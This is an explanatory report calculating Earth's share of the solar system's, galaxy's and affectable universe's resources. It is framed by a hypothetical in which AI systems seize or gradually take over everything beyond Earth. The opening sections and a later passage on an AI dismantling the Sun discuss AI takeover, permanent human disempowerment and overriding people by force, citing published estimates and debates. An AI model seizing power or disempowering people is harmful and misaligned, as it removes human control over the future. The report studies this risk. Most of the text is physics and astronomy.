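# Earth's share of the matter, energy and time an expanding civilization could reach

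## What is being compared, and in what units

A civilization that spread outward from Earth could in principle use an enormous quantity of matter and energy, most of it in other galaxies. Earth is a very small share of that total. The size of that share matters in debates about artificial intelligence because some writers expect a future in which humanity survives and keeps Earth while AI systems take everything else.

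### The scenario

Suppose AI systems come to hold effectively all power over what happens beyond Earth. They might seize it quickly, or gradually take over enough of the economy that human decisions have little effect. Either way, people still live on Earth and keep its oceans, its soil and the same sunshine as today. They cannot mine asteroids, build on Mars or send a probe to another star, because the AI systems control all of that and people have no means of disputing it. This report calls this arrangement a *terrestrial reservation*. The arithmetic would be the same if an alien civilization held the rest of the universe instead of an AI.

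*Permanent disempowerment is the baseline*, an essay on LessWrong (an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk), treats something close to this as a likely result of the present course of AI development. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could keep humanity alive using very few resources, so even a slight regard for human welfare would be enough to make it do so, but not enough to make it give up a large part of the universe. Humanity might then live quite well on what the essay calls a "tiny sliver" of the resources it could have had. In the comments, one person defending the argument guesses that humanity has about a 2% chance of capturing a significant part of those resources and a 20% chance of extinction, which leaves most of the remaining probability for permanent disempowerment. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety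 group Redwood Research, gives a comparable guess of about 25% for extinction, assuming that AIs with aims their developers never intended have already taken over.

The small share left to humanity need not be Earth. Redwood Research ranks the ways of keeping humanity in existence by how much the AIs would have to give up. They would give up the most by leaving the planet intact, less by keeping human bodies alive in a shelter while industry wrecks the biosphere, and less still by keeping people only as uploads (software that reproduces the workings of their brains). Reserving Earth for humans is therefore a generous version of a small concession. It is also much easier to measure than the alternatives, because Earth's size and the strength of its sunlight are known, while nobody can say how much computer hardware an AI would set aside for uploaded people.

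Earth's share matters partly because of how existential risk is defined. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) counts a risk as existential if its bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction qualifies, but whether confining humanity to a comfortable reservation does depends on what counts as "drastically". Without a figure for Earth's share, two people could disagree about whether the same future is an existential catastrophe. AIs built on Earth also complicate the definition, because they are arguably Earth-originating intelligent life themselves. Whether a universe full of them would fulfil that potential might depend on what they do there.

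The number also comes up in a debate about whether a superintelligence would leave Earth alone, where both sides agree that Earth's share is tiny. Some technologists who favour fast AI development think it would, because the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI) disagrees in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The essay argues that sparing Earth would still mean giving up a small amount of resources, and that an AI with no fondness for anything on Earth would have no reason to do so.

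Others doubt that the share matters much to the people living through the transition to an AI-managed world. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) argues that almost every individual already has no say over the direction of civilization, so the transition might make little practical difference to most of them. That seems a fair point about daily life, but it doesn't change how much matter and energy would leave human control. An upheaval that most individuals barely noticed could still prevent nearly everything their descendants might have built.

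### The idea of a cosmic endowment

The term "cosmic endowment", for the whole of which Earth would be a part, grew out of a 2003 paper by Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. He wrote of a "common endowment of negentropy" (roughly, the order in matter and energy that makes useful work possible), which the stars run down whether or not anyone uses it. He counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and noted that this was a small portion of what a civilization could colonize. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he lifted that restriction and considered how many stars self-copying probes could reach at 50% or 99% of the speed of light before the expansion of space carries the rest out of range. He then converted stars into watts, watts into computer operations and operations into lives, in a passage reprinted in the LessWrong post *Nick Bostrom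 how big is the cosmic endowment*. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* gives the total as at least 10^85 operations. The philosopher Toby Ord supplied an outer limit that does not depend on a guess about spacecraft. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) defined the *affectable universe* as the region we can still causally affect, meaning everywhere that a light signal leaving Earth now could ever reach. Nothing travels faster than light, so no technology consistent with known physics could enlarge this region.

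The term *cosmic endowment* is used loosely. LessWrong's *Cosmic endowment* entry counts the stars that probes from Earth could reach, whereas the Effective Altruism Forum wiki defines the term as the stock of physical resources accessible to humanity. A count of stars leaves out the gas between them, black holes and dark matter, which together far outweigh the stars. This report therefore uses the broader sense, in which the cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could in principle use.

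### Earth on one side, three possible totals on the other

Earth's side of the comparison, the numerator of the fraction, has three parts: the planet's mass, the sunlight that strikes it, and how long people could go on living there. The sunlight includes what clouds and ice reflect back into space. Counting all of it is generous, since humanity currently uses about 12 trillion watts by Ord's figure, roughly a ten-thousandth of the total. But it is fairer than counting only what humanity uses now, because sunlight also powers forests, crops and weather, and people on a reservation could learn to use more of it.

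The numerator excludes the Moon, the other planets and any industry in space. If humanity could put solar collectors in orbit, it would no longer be confined to Earth, and its share could grow with every collector it launched. A more generous arrangement that also gave people the Moon would add only a little over 1% to Earth's mass.

The denominator is harder to settle, because it depends on how far the other civilization gets. Ord points out that matter in the universe comes in clumps of a few natural sizes, and that a civilization would probably find it substantially easier to make full use of one clump than to move up to the next size. The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev based his scale on the same observation, ranking civilizations by whether they control the starlight available to a planet, a star or a galaxy. Ord added the affectable universe as a further level. This gives three totals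 to compare Earth with, those for a star, a galaxy and the affectable universe.

The smallest total covers the solar system. It includes the matter of the Sun and everything that orbits it, plus all the light the Sun emits, most of which a *Dyson swarm* (a cloud of collectors around the star) could capture. This is the only relevant total for someone who believes that travel between stars will never be practical. The next total covers the Milky Way, for a civilization that can travel between stars but not between galaxies.

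The largest region that a civilization starting from Earth could ever affect is the *affectable universe*, a sphere about 16.5 billion light-years in radius. That radius is a *comoving distance*, which equals the actual distance today and leaves out the future expansion of space. It is calculated using the *standard cosmological model*, in which dark energy has constant density and makes the expansion accelerate forever. Most of the galaxies that telescopes can see lie outside this sphere, so the "observable universe" would be the wrong denominator. Spacecraft travel more slowly than light, so the part of the affectable universe that they could reach at a given top speed, the *settleable region*, is smaller.

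### Orders of magnitude, power and energy, stocks and flows

Fractions this small are easier to handle in orders of magnitude. One *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so a country of 100 million people is four orders of magnitude larger than a town of 10,000. Multiplying quantities means adding their orders of magnitude. By Ord's figures, the Milky Way is about 10^11 times as luminous as the Sun, so Earth's share of the galaxy's light is about eleven orders of magnitude smaller than its share of the Sun's. Getting a quantity wrong by a factor of two changes the answer by only 0.3 of an order, which helps because many of the inputs are rough.

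*Power* is the rate at which *energy* is released or used, and one watt is one joule per second. A human body runs on about 100 watts, as MIRI notes. Over a life of eighty years (about 2.5 billion seconds), that adds up to about 2.5 × 10^11 joules. "How much of the Sun's power reaches Earth?" and "How much of the energy the Sun will ever release reaches Earth while people live there?" have different answers.

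Planets and gas clouds are a *stock*, like the coal in a seam, and starlight is a *flow*, like the sunlight on the field above it. A landowner who uses neither for a century still has the coal, but that century's sunlight is gone.

To convert a share of a flow, such as power, into a share of a total, such as energy, we need to know how long each party can use the flow. Suppose the Sun's output is steady, and people could use Earth's sunlight for one billion years while an AI collected the Sun's light for ten billion. Earth's share of the total energy would then be a tenth of its share of the power.

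The calculations draw on five measured quantities.

| Quantity | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sun's luminosity (total light output) | 3.83 × 10^26 W | a flow of energy |
| Sun's mass | 1.99 × 10^30 kg | a stock of matter |
| Earth's mean radius | 6,371 km | the size of the target that sunlight strikes |
| Earth's mean distance from the Sun | 1.496 × 10^8 km | how thinly sunlight has spread by the time it arrives |
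| Earth's mass | 5.97 × 10^24 kg | a stock of matter |

Converting watts to joules also requires the length of a year, about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds. Astronomers know all these values to at least the precision shown, so they add almost nothing to the uncertainty of the results. The uncertain inputs concern distant galaxies, future technology and very long times.

### A share of resources is not yet a share of value

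The calculations that use these constants give shares of resources. Converting these to shares of value requires a further premise about ethics and about what the owners do with their resources. A fraction of the resources equals the same fraction of the value only if value is proportional to resources.

To see how much that premise can matter, suppose the value a civilization gets from an amount of resources R grows as R^a, with the same rule for both sides. A gap of n orders of magnitude in resources then becomes a gap of a × n orders in value. With a = 1, the two gaps are equal. With a = 1/2, four times the resources bring only twice the value, so a gap of twenty orders in resources shrinks to ten in value. If value instead levels off completely once some modest need has been met, a single planet could be worth almost as much as a galaxy.

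Bostrom describes the kind of ethical view that comes closest to a = 1. It adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, without giving a life less weight because many other happy people exist or because it comes late. He argues that the loss of cosmic resources is enormous even if only some significant component of the good adds up this way.

Bostrom is much less sure about a single person now alive. Once basic needs are met, more material goods bring less and less benefit, and Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. But advanced technology may offer new ways to turn resources into well-being, especially longer lives and greater mental powers, and Bostrom sees no clear reason why their benefits should diminish sharply.

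The two sides may also differ in how many lives they support with the same resources. Bostrom estimates that the stars of the Virgo Supercluster could support about fifteen orders of magnitude more minds running on computers than biological humans. If people on Earth stayed biological while the civilization elsewhere was digital, they would therefore make up a far smaller share of all minds than Earth's share of the starlight suggests. A headcount may not measure value at all. One commenter on *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment* objects that future beings might be copyable and practically immortal, or might live as swarms with no clear individuals, in which case human standards would be little help in judging the value of their existence.

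Earth's share of the value in the affectable universe could be very different from its share of the matter and energy, depending on what the AIs do with their portion. If they filled the galaxies with machinery that nobody experiences or enjoys, Earth might contain all the value but still only a tiny fraction of the matter and energy. If they filled the galaxies with suffering, the total value could be negative, and a percentage of it would be meaningless.

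## Earth's share of the Sun's output

The Sun shines equally in all directions, so the share of its power that Earth receives depends only on Earth's radius R and its distance from the Sun d.

### One part in 2.2 billion

Imagine a sphere centred on the Sun and just large enough for Earth to sit on its surface. All the Sun's light passes through this sphere, which has an area of 4πd², or 2.81 × 10^23 square metres. Earth blocks a small patch of it. Earth is a ball, but its shadow is a flat disc, so the patch has an area of πR², or 1.28 × 10^14 square metres. Dividing the disc by the sphere gives Earth's share:

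πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² = (6.371 × 10^6 m)² / (4 × (1.496 × 10^11 m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. The Sun's luminosity is 3.83 × 10^26 W, so Earth's share is 1.74 × 10^17 W, or 174,000 trillion watts.

A more careful calculation barely changes the answer. Earth bulges slightly at the equator, so the equatorial radius gives 4.54 × 10^-10 and the polar radius 4.51 × 10^-10. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, uses the equatorial figure in the MIRI essay to work out how much energy an AI would give up by sparing Earth's sunlight. Counting the lowest 100 km of the atmosphere as part of the target would add about 3%. Earth's orbit is slightly oval, so the planet receives about 7% more light in early January than in early July, but this averages out over the year. The Sun's slow brightening doesn't change the fraction, because the extra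 light goes out in every direction.

Satellites provide a check on the number of watts by measuring the *solar constant*, the power of the sunlight falling on one square metre that faces the Sun, above the atmosphere and at Earth's average distance. The International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) put it at 1,361 W, give or take 1 W. That value comes from an instrument NASA launched in 2003, and several later instruments have confirmed it, according to *Irradiance Variations of the Sun and Sun-Like Stars* (2021). Despite its name, the solar constant typically rises by about 0.1% between the low and high points of the Sun's 11-year cycle, as *Magnitudes and Timescales of Total Solar Irradiance Variability* (2016) notes. Multiplying 1,361 W by the area of Earth's disc gives 1.74 × 10^17 W again.

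This agreement does not independently confirm the fraction. Nobody can collect and measure all of the Sun's light, so the IAU estimate of the Sun's luminosity is the solar constant multiplied by the area of the big sphere. Dividing by that area again was bound to give the same number. Satellite measurements show how many watts reach Earth, but the fraction depends on R, d and the assumption that the Sun is equally bright from every side.

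### What happens to the sunlight

NASA puts Earth's average *albedo*, the fraction of incoming sunlight that a planet reflects, at about 0.30. Earth reflects about 5.2 × 10^16 W, mostly from clouds, ice and bright ground, and absorbs the other 1.2 × 10^17 W. Counting only the absorbed light would lower Earth's share to 3.2 × 10^-10, a drop of 0.15 orders of magnitude. The reflected light still belongs in the reservation's share, since people could in principle catch some of it. Albedo can also change a lot. NASA gives 0.84 for an Earth covered in ice and 0.14 for one covered in dark forest.

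Humanity's own energy use is well above Ord's 12 trillion watts, according to recent data. The Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, puts world energy supply in 2025 at 600 exajoules (6.0 × 10^20 J) in its annual *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That is an average of 19 trillion watts, or about one part in 9,000 of the sunlight that Earth intercepts, so Earth receives the year's supply from the Sun in just under an hour.

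The Energy Institute counts only commercially traded fuels, which leaves out the firewood that people gather for themselves. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, gives a higher total, 655 exajoules, or 21 trillion watts, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). The difference between the two totals doesn't affect this comparison.

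### Power that does not come from the Sun

To get power not already included in Earth's 4.5 × 10^-10 share of the Sun's output, people on a reservation would have to use the heat inside the planet, the tides or nuclear fuel. Many of the other obvious sources get their energy from sunlight. The Sun's heat drives the wind and lifts the water that later runs through dams. Wood and crops store solar energy that plants have captured, and coal and oil store sunlight from the distant past.

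Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, a study of how much energy a civilization can use without ruining its planet, put the heat from radioactive decay inside Earth at 0.074 W per square metre of the planet's surface. That comes to 38 trillion watts for the whole globe. Heat left over from Earth's formation brings the total flow to about 47 trillion watts by the usual estimate. The tides, which draw on the energy of Earth's rotation, dissipate roughly 4 trillion watts more. Internal heat and tides together could in principle run today's economy more than twice over if people captured all of that energy, but they amount to only about 0.03% of the sunlight Earth intercepts.

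People might try to draw down Earth's rotational energy and internal heat faster than nature does. Earth intercepts about 5.5 × 10^24 J of sunlight a year. Stopping the planet's rotation altogether would yield about 2 × 10^29 J, equal to only about 40,000 years of that sunlight. The interior holds more energy as heat, very roughly 10^31 J, or a couple of million years' worth, but nearly all of it lies far below any depth that people have drilled.

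Nuclear fusion looks more promising, because its fuel is in seawater. *Deuterium* is a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses far more readily than the ordinary kind. The amount of energy available from it is easy to estimate:

1. The oceans have a mass of about 1.4 × 10^21 kg. Hydrogen makes up a ninth of the mass of water, so they contain about 1.6 × 10^20 kg of hydrogen.
2. About one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium, which weighs twice as much as ordinary hydrogen. That makes about 4.9 × 10^16 kg of deuterium.
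3. Fusing a kilogram of deuterium, and then fusing the tritium and helium-3 that the first reactions produce, releases about 3.5 × 10^14 J.
4. The total is about 1.7 × 10^31 J.

At today's rate of energy use, the energy from the deuterium would last about 28 billion years, twice the present age of the universe, but it equals only about three million years of the sunlight reaching Earth. If reactors could manage only the first fusion reactions, the total would fall to about 4 × 10^30 J, or less than a million years of sunlight. Spread evenly over a billion years, the larger total would add just 0.3% to the power Earth receives from the Sun.

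The oceans hold enough ordinary hydrogen to release nearly 10^35 J by fusion, equal to some 18 billion years of intercepted sunlight. Stars run on this reaction, but it is so slow that a cubic metre of the Sun's core produces only a few hundred watts, and nobody has a credible way to make it work in a reactor. Someone may eventually find one, so the heat that the fuel would give off is a much better reason than a shortage of fuel to think that the reservation's power must stay close to its sunlight.

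### The waste-heat ceiling

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car engine warms the air around it, and the energy that moves the car becomes heat in the brakes, the tyres and the air. A more efficient machine does more with each joule, but that joule still turns into heat.

Earth is surrounded by a vacuum, so it can get rid of heat only by radiating it away as infrared light. The power that a warm body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). Temperature therefore rises with the fourth root of power:

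T = (P / 4πR²σ)^(1/4)

Here P is the power that Earth must radiate, 4πR² is the area of its whole surface (5.1 × 10^14 square metres), and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 W per square metre per K⁴. Setting P to the 1.2 × 10^17 W of sunlight that Earth absorbs gives 255 K, or −18 °C. This is Earth's *effective temperature*, the temperature of a black ball of Earth's size that gave off the same amount of heat. The ground is warmer, at 288 K (15 °C) on average, because greenhouse gases trap some of the heat.

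If people burned enough fusion fuel to double the power Earth must radiate, to 2.4 × 10^17 W, the effective temperature would rise by a factor of 1.19 (the fourth root of 2), from 255 K to 303 K. If the greenhouse effect kept its present strength, the average surface temperature would rise by the same factor, from 288 K to 342 K (69 °C).

Conditions would become dangerous long before that. Balbi and Lingam use two warming thresholds. The first is about 6 K, which earlier modelling suggests might cause a global collapse of biodiversity if it happened quickly. The second is about 42 K, which would bring the surface to around 330 K. At about that temperature a planet can enter a *moist greenhouse* state, in which it may lose much of its water. By their formula, warming would reach the first threshold when waste heat equalled about 8% of the absorbed sunlight, and the second at about 75%.

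| Waste heat added, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Effective temperature | Average surface temperature | Total power, compared with the sunlight Earth intercepts now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 255 K | 288 K (15 °C) | 1 |
| 8% | 260 K | 294 K (21 °C) | 1.06 times |
| 75% | 293 K | 331 K (58 °C) | 1.5 times |
| 100% | 303 K | 342 K (69 °C) | 1.7 times |
| 900% | 453 K | 512 K (239 °C) | 7.3 times |

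Even in the last row, where Earth is as hot as a kitchen oven, its power would have risen less than tenfold. At the second threshold, where Earth is barely habitable, if at all, its share would be about 7 × 10^-10 instead of 4.5 × 10^-10, a gain of 0.2 orders of magnitude.

These temperatures come from a very simple model, which probably sets the ceiling too high. Balbi and Lingam compared their model with detailed climate simulations of the warming from waste heat that the United States and western Europe might produce by 2100. The model gave a warming of 0.36 K, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. The model also leaves out changes in the atmosphere as the planet warms, such as an increase in water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas.

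The IEA estimates in *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* that energy demand grew by 1.3% that year. If demand kept growing at that rate and people met it with fusion, waste heat would reach the first threshold, the 8% mark, in a little under 500 years.

### Ways round the ceiling

Sending Earth extra energy from mirrors or solar panels in space, as a generous AI might, would not avoid the problem of waste heat. Balbi and Lingam point out that energy from outside warms the planet just as a reactor on the ground would.

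Solar panels on the ground cause less warming, because much of the light they capture would have turned into heat anyway. They add heat only by being darker than whatever they cover. But if perfectly black panels covered the whole planet, they would absorb the 30% of sunlight that Earth now reflects, warming the surface by about 27 K. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a warming of 12 K could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for placental mammals, including humans. Counting all intercepted sunlight as usable therefore overstates the energy available on Earth.

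People could make room for more waste heat by letting in less sunlight, for example by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Each watt of sunlight they kept out would let them release another watt from their machines. Even if they reflected all sunlight, eliminated the greenhouse effect and grew their food under lamps, Earth's surface at 330 K could radiate at most 3.4 × 10^17 W, only about twice the sunlight that Earth intercepts now.

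Concentrating the heat seems to be the only physically possible way around this limit. A radiator at 1,000 K emits more than a hundred times as much power per square metre as ground at 288 K, so radiators covering about 6% of Earth's surface could in principle shed ten times the power of the intercepted sunlight. But the air and clouds would absorb some of this radiation on its way out, and absorbing just a tenth of it would more than double the heat that Earth takes in. The radiators would therefore have to stand above nearly all of the atmosphere, which would effectively make them industry in space, and the reservation rules that out.

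Earth would become uninhabitable if imported energy or a new fuel raised its power supply to ten times its current share of the Sun's output. An AI that wanted to give humanity that much power would have to let people use most of it away from Earth.

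## Earth's share of the solar system's matter

Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light but holds a larger share of the solar system's matter. It makes up about three millionths of the solar system's total mass and about half the combined mass of the rocky planets.

### Weighing Earth against the Sun and planets

Astronomers measure a planet's pull on spacecraft and moons to find GM, the gravitational constant G multiplied by the planet's mass M. They know Earth's GM extremely well but G only to about one part in 45,000, and that uncertainty carries over into any mass they calculate in kilograms. Dividing one body's GM by another's gives the ratio of their masses without this uncertainty, because G cancels.

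JPL's *Astrodynamic Parameters*, a reference page from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lists 398,600 km³/s² for Earth and 1.327 × 10^11 km³/s² for the Sun:

398,600 / (1.327 × 10^11) ≈ 3.0 × 10^-6

The Sun has the mass of about 333,000 Earths. It makes up over 99.8% of the solar system's known mass, according to HyperPhysics' *Sun*, a university reference page, so including the rest of the solar system barely changes Earth's share. Earth's share of the mass is small, but it is more than 6,000 times Earth's share of the sunlight.

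The GM values of the eight planets add up to 1.78 × 10^8 km³/s², or 447 times Earth's, so Earth has 0.22% of the planets' combined mass. Jupiter has 71%. The GM values of the four rocky planets (Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars) add up to 788,000 km³/s². Earth accounts for 50.6% of that, and Venus for most of the rest.

Adding the planets' moons, the asteroid belt and the Kuiper belt, a band of icy bodies beyond Neptune, to the four rocky planets lowers Earth's share of the mass only from 51% to 48%. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) puts the whole asteroid belt at 2 × 10^21 kg, about a three-thousandth of Earth's mass. The Kuiper belt has a mass of about 10^23 kg. The Oort cloud, a distant shell of comets that nobody has observed directly, could be much heavier. Harry's figure of 2 × 10^25 kg, over three Earth masses, would lower Earth's share to about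 18%.

### Counting by element

Earth is made almost entirely of elements heavier than hydrogen and helium, such as iron, oxygen and silicon. These heavier elements make up only a small part of the Sun, but the Sun is so massive that it still contains most of the solar system's supply.

*The Chemical Composition of the Sun* (2025) puts heavy elements at 1.60% of the Sun's mass. *Solar chemical composition* (2026) gives a lower figure of 1.40% for the Sun's outer layers, give or take 0.06 percentage points. If these proportions held throughout the Sun, it would contain between 4,700 and 5,300 Earth masses of heavy elements. The true total is probably several per cent higher, because heavy elements have sunk from the outer layers towards the centre.

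Iron makes up 0.13% of the Sun's mass, or about 430 Earth masses. Earth is roughly a third iron, so the Sun has about 1,300 times as much iron as Earth.

The giant planets are harder to assess because most of their material lies far below the clouds. If Jupiter and Saturn had the same proportions of elements as the Sun, they would together hold about 6 Earth masses of heavy elements, but models of their interiors generally suggest several times more. Uranus and Neptune must consist mostly of heavy elements. Neptune has less than a fifth of Saturn's mass, so its gravity should compress it less, yet it is more than twice as dense. The four giants together probably hold 30 to 100 Earth masses of heavy elements.

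| Matter counted | Total, in Earth masses | Earth's share |
|---|---|---|
| The four rocky planets | 2.0 | 51% |
| Heavy elements in all eight planets | roughly 30 to 100 | 1% to 3% |
| All eight planets | 447 | 0.22% |
| Heavy elements in the Sun | about 5,000 | 0.02% (Earth compared with the Sun) |
| The whole solar system | 333,000 | 0.0003% |

Earth's share is more than 100,000 times smaller in the last row than in the first. The first row would matter most to a civilization that could mine only solid ground.

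### The energy needed to take a planet apart

Gravity holds a planet together. Taking one apart completely means lifting every piece of it away from all the others, and the minimum energy for this is the planet's *gravitational binding energy*. For a ball of uniform density, with mass M and radius R, it is:

U = 3GM² / 5R

If Earth's density were uniform, its gravitational binding energy, the energy needed to dismantle it, would be 2.2 × 10^32 J. The Sun emits 3.3 × 10^31 J a day, so a civilization that captured all its light would collect that much in 6.8 days. Collecting it from only the sunlight that strikes Earth would take about 41 million years. Earth's dense core raises the binding energy, so the actual time with all the Sun's light would be about seven and a half days.

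The other planets' masses and radii in *Planetary Fact Sheets*, a copy of NASA's archived data, give the following results, again assuming uniform density.

| Planet | Mass (Earth = 1) | Binding energy | Equivalent time at the Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.055 | 1.8 × 10^30 J | 1.3 hours |
| Mars | 0.11 | 4.9 × 10^30 J | 3.5 hours |
| Venus | 0.82 | 1.6 × 10^32 J | 4.7 days |
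| Earth | 1 | 2.2 × 10^32 J | 6.8 days |
| Uranus | 14.5 | 1.2 × 10^34 J | 1 year |
| Neptune | 17 | 1.7 × 10^34 J | 1.4 years |
| Saturn | 95 | 2.2 × 10^35 J | 18 years |
| Jupiter | 318 | 2.1 × 10^36 J | 170 years |

These are minimum energies, and any real method would waste some energy. Machines would also have to dig up the material, carry it away and get rid of the heat, so dismantling Earth could take far longer than a week. But the table shows that energy alone would not put the giant planets out of reach. Dismantling Neptune would take about 77 times as much energy as dismantling Earth and yield 17 times the mass, most of it heavy elements.

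### Lifting matter out of the Sun

Removing matter from the Sun, or *star lifting*, would be much harder. David Criswell popularised the idea in 1985. In the version Harry describes, a swarm of mirrors concentrates sunlight on a small patch of the Sun's surface, heating the gas until it escapes. The gas has to reach about 618 km/s, compared with 11 km/s for a rocket leaving Earth. The builders would then have to catch the gas and separate out the elements they wanted.

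The minimum energy needed to lift a kilogram from the Sun's surface is GM/R, where M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, or 1.9 × 10^11 J. This is about 3,000 times the energy needed to lift a kilogram off Earth. Lifting an Earth mass of solar gas would therefore take about 94 years of the Sun's full output.

Most of the gas lifted from the Sun would be hydrogen and helium. To collect an Earth mass of heavy elements, the builders would have to lift 60 to 70 Earth masses of gas, which would take as much energy as the Sun emits in 6,000 to 7,000 years. Venus would provide almost as much rock and metal for less energy than the Sun emits in five days. Per kilogram, heavy elements from the Sun would take about 400,000 times as much energy to collect as those from Venus. The gap would be smaller if the builders also wanted the hydrogen as fuel, or could recover energy by letting unwanted gas fall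 back.

Scoggins and Kipping (2022), in *Lazarus Stars*, studied star lifting as a way to keep the sunlight on Earth constant as the Sun slowly brightens. Removing some of the Sun's mass would slow the fusion in its core. This would mean lifting about 2 × 10^19 kg a year, roughly 2% of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. At that rate, lifting one Earth mass would take 300,000 years. By the GM/R formula, sustaining the rate would take only 0.03% of the Sun's output, but an earlier estimate for a method using lasers implies about 3%.

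Harry considers a faster rate, 5 × 10^19 kg a year, and estimates that the collectors would need less than 1% of Mercury's mass. But debris from one collision in the swarm could cause many more, and Harry doubts that such a swarm could last for very long periods. The Sun also loses matter naturally through the solar wind, the stream of particles that constantly leaves it. Harry puts this loss at 3 × 10^16 kg a year, or an Earth mass every 200 million years.

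### Would an AI take the whole Sun?

Some people in the debate about AI expect a superintelligence to turn at least half the Sun into computers and other machines, probably within 10,000 years. They argue that the Sun's mass would be more useful to an AI than its light. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a computer's maximum possible speed is proportional to the energy it contains, nearly all of which is in its mass. Computers could also, in principle, be designed to use very little power, which could make mass the scarce resource. The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years.

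On this view, AIs competing with one another would race to claim the Sun's matter. A single AI with no rivals could wait, but it would still have a reason to act soon, because fusion in the Sun's core permanently uses up hydrogen that the AI could remove and save for later.

The proposed speed seems to be the weakest part of this argument. The uniform-density formula gives the Sun a binding energy equal to about 19 million years of its output. The Sun is much denser in the middle, which roughly triples that figure, but its internal heat could supply about half the energy needed. Taking the whole Sun apart in 10,000 years would therefore require about 3,000 times its present output.

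Fusion could provide the energy, since turning a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases enough to lift more than 3,000 kg of gas off the Sun's surface. But the process would have to be extremely efficient to be safe for anyone living on Earth. If 1% of the energy escaped as heat and light, the Sun's surroundings would shine 30 times as brightly as the Sun does now, and a reservation on Earth would need a shield to survive.

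Other critics doubt that an AI would gain much. It could build its first industry with only a thousandth of the Sun's mass, then send probes to neighbouring stars and dismantle those instead. That thousandth is still 333 Earth masses, more than the mass of Jupiter. The delay might be only a few years. It is also not obvious that an AI that seized power would care enough about using every star to do any of this.

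There is also a moral objection to dismantling the Sun. Many people would want to keep living on Earth under real sunlight, and dismantling the Sun would probably mean overriding them by force. Defenders reply that artificial light could closely imitate sunlight using less than a billionth of the Sun's present output. That figure is right, since Earth intercepts only 4.5 × 10^-10 of that output. But the reply doesn't address the use of force, and people on a reservation would depend on the AI to keep the light on.

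Harry proposes an artificial sun to keep Earth habitable as the real one ages. Reactors floating in the giant planets' atmospheres would fuse helium and hydrogen, and lasers would beam the energy to Earth. Harry estimates that these planets, which would not be part of the reservation, contain enough fuel to release 4.9 × 10^40 J. That would replace Earth's sunlight at its present strength for about nine million billion years.

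### Earth's own mass as a store of energy

By E = mc², Earth's mass is equivalent to 5.4 × 10^41 J of energy, which is as much as the Sun emits in 44 million years and about 100 million times the sunlight that Earth intercepts in a billion years. Earth's share of the solar system's mass-energy is the same as its share of the mass, three parts in a million, because the formula applies to all matter.

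Known methods could extract hardly any of Earth's mass-energy. Fusion releases energy when light elements combine into heavier ones, up to about iron, and Earth is already about a third iron. The oxygen, silicon and magnesium in its rocks could in principle fuse further, but only at temperatures above a billion degrees, such as those inside massive stars late in their lives. Fusing all of Earth's lighter elements into iron would release roughly 0.04% of the planet's mass-energy, while fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass-energy.

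Converting even 0.04% of Earth's mass to energy would release about 2 × 10^38 J, or tens of trillions of years of Earth's sunlight. But extracting it would mean feeding the ground, the oceans and the mantle into reactors, which would destroy the reservation. Uranium and thorium are more practical fuels. Splitting every atom of both in Earth's crust and mantle would yield very roughly 3 × 10^31 J, or about six million years of sunlight. Most of that fuel is thinly spread through rock far below any mine.

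A machine that could turn any rock entirely into energy would not help much either, because waste heat would still limit power use on Earth to about 3.4 × 10^17 W. Running the machine at that rate for a billion years would consume 1.2 × 10^17 kg of rock, which is about the mass of an asteroid 40 km across, or one part in 50 million of Earth's mass. People could use the rest of Earth's mass as fuel only over far longer periods, or by taking it off the planet.

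## How many galaxies can be reached

The expansion of space limits how many galaxies a civilization can reach. About 20 billion lie within that limit, but reaching nearly all of them would take spacecraft almost as fast as light. Slower craft would reach far fewer, and some physicists doubt that a small probe could survive travel at close to the speed of light.

### Why the limit is finite

Distant galaxies are moving away from one another because the space between them is growing. Gravity holds together the Local Group (the Milky Way, Andromeda and a few dozen smaller galaxies), but everything outside it is getting further away. Cosmologists describe this growth with the *scale factor*, a(t), which is 1 today and will be 2 when the distances between far-apart galaxies have doubled. Comoving distance is the actual distance divided by a(t), so a distant galaxy's comoving distance hardly changes.

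Light travels one light-year a year. When the scale factor is 2, that light-year will count as only half a light-year of comoving distance. In a short time dt, light covers a comoving distance of c dt / a(t). Adding up these steps from today, t₀, to the infinite future gives the greatest distance that a signal leaving Earth now could ever cover:

R = ∫ c dt / a(t), from t₀ to ∞

In the standard cosmological model, the expansion accelerates until distances double about every 12 billion years. With Ord's inputs, the next doubling takes 11 billion years, and light leaving Earth now covers 7.9 billion light-years of comoving distance in that time. It covers 4.3 billion during the following doubling, then 2.2 billion, then 1.1 billion. The total approaches 16.5 billion light-years but never passes it. If distances grew only in proportion to time, the total would increase without limit, and light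 would eventually reach every galaxy.

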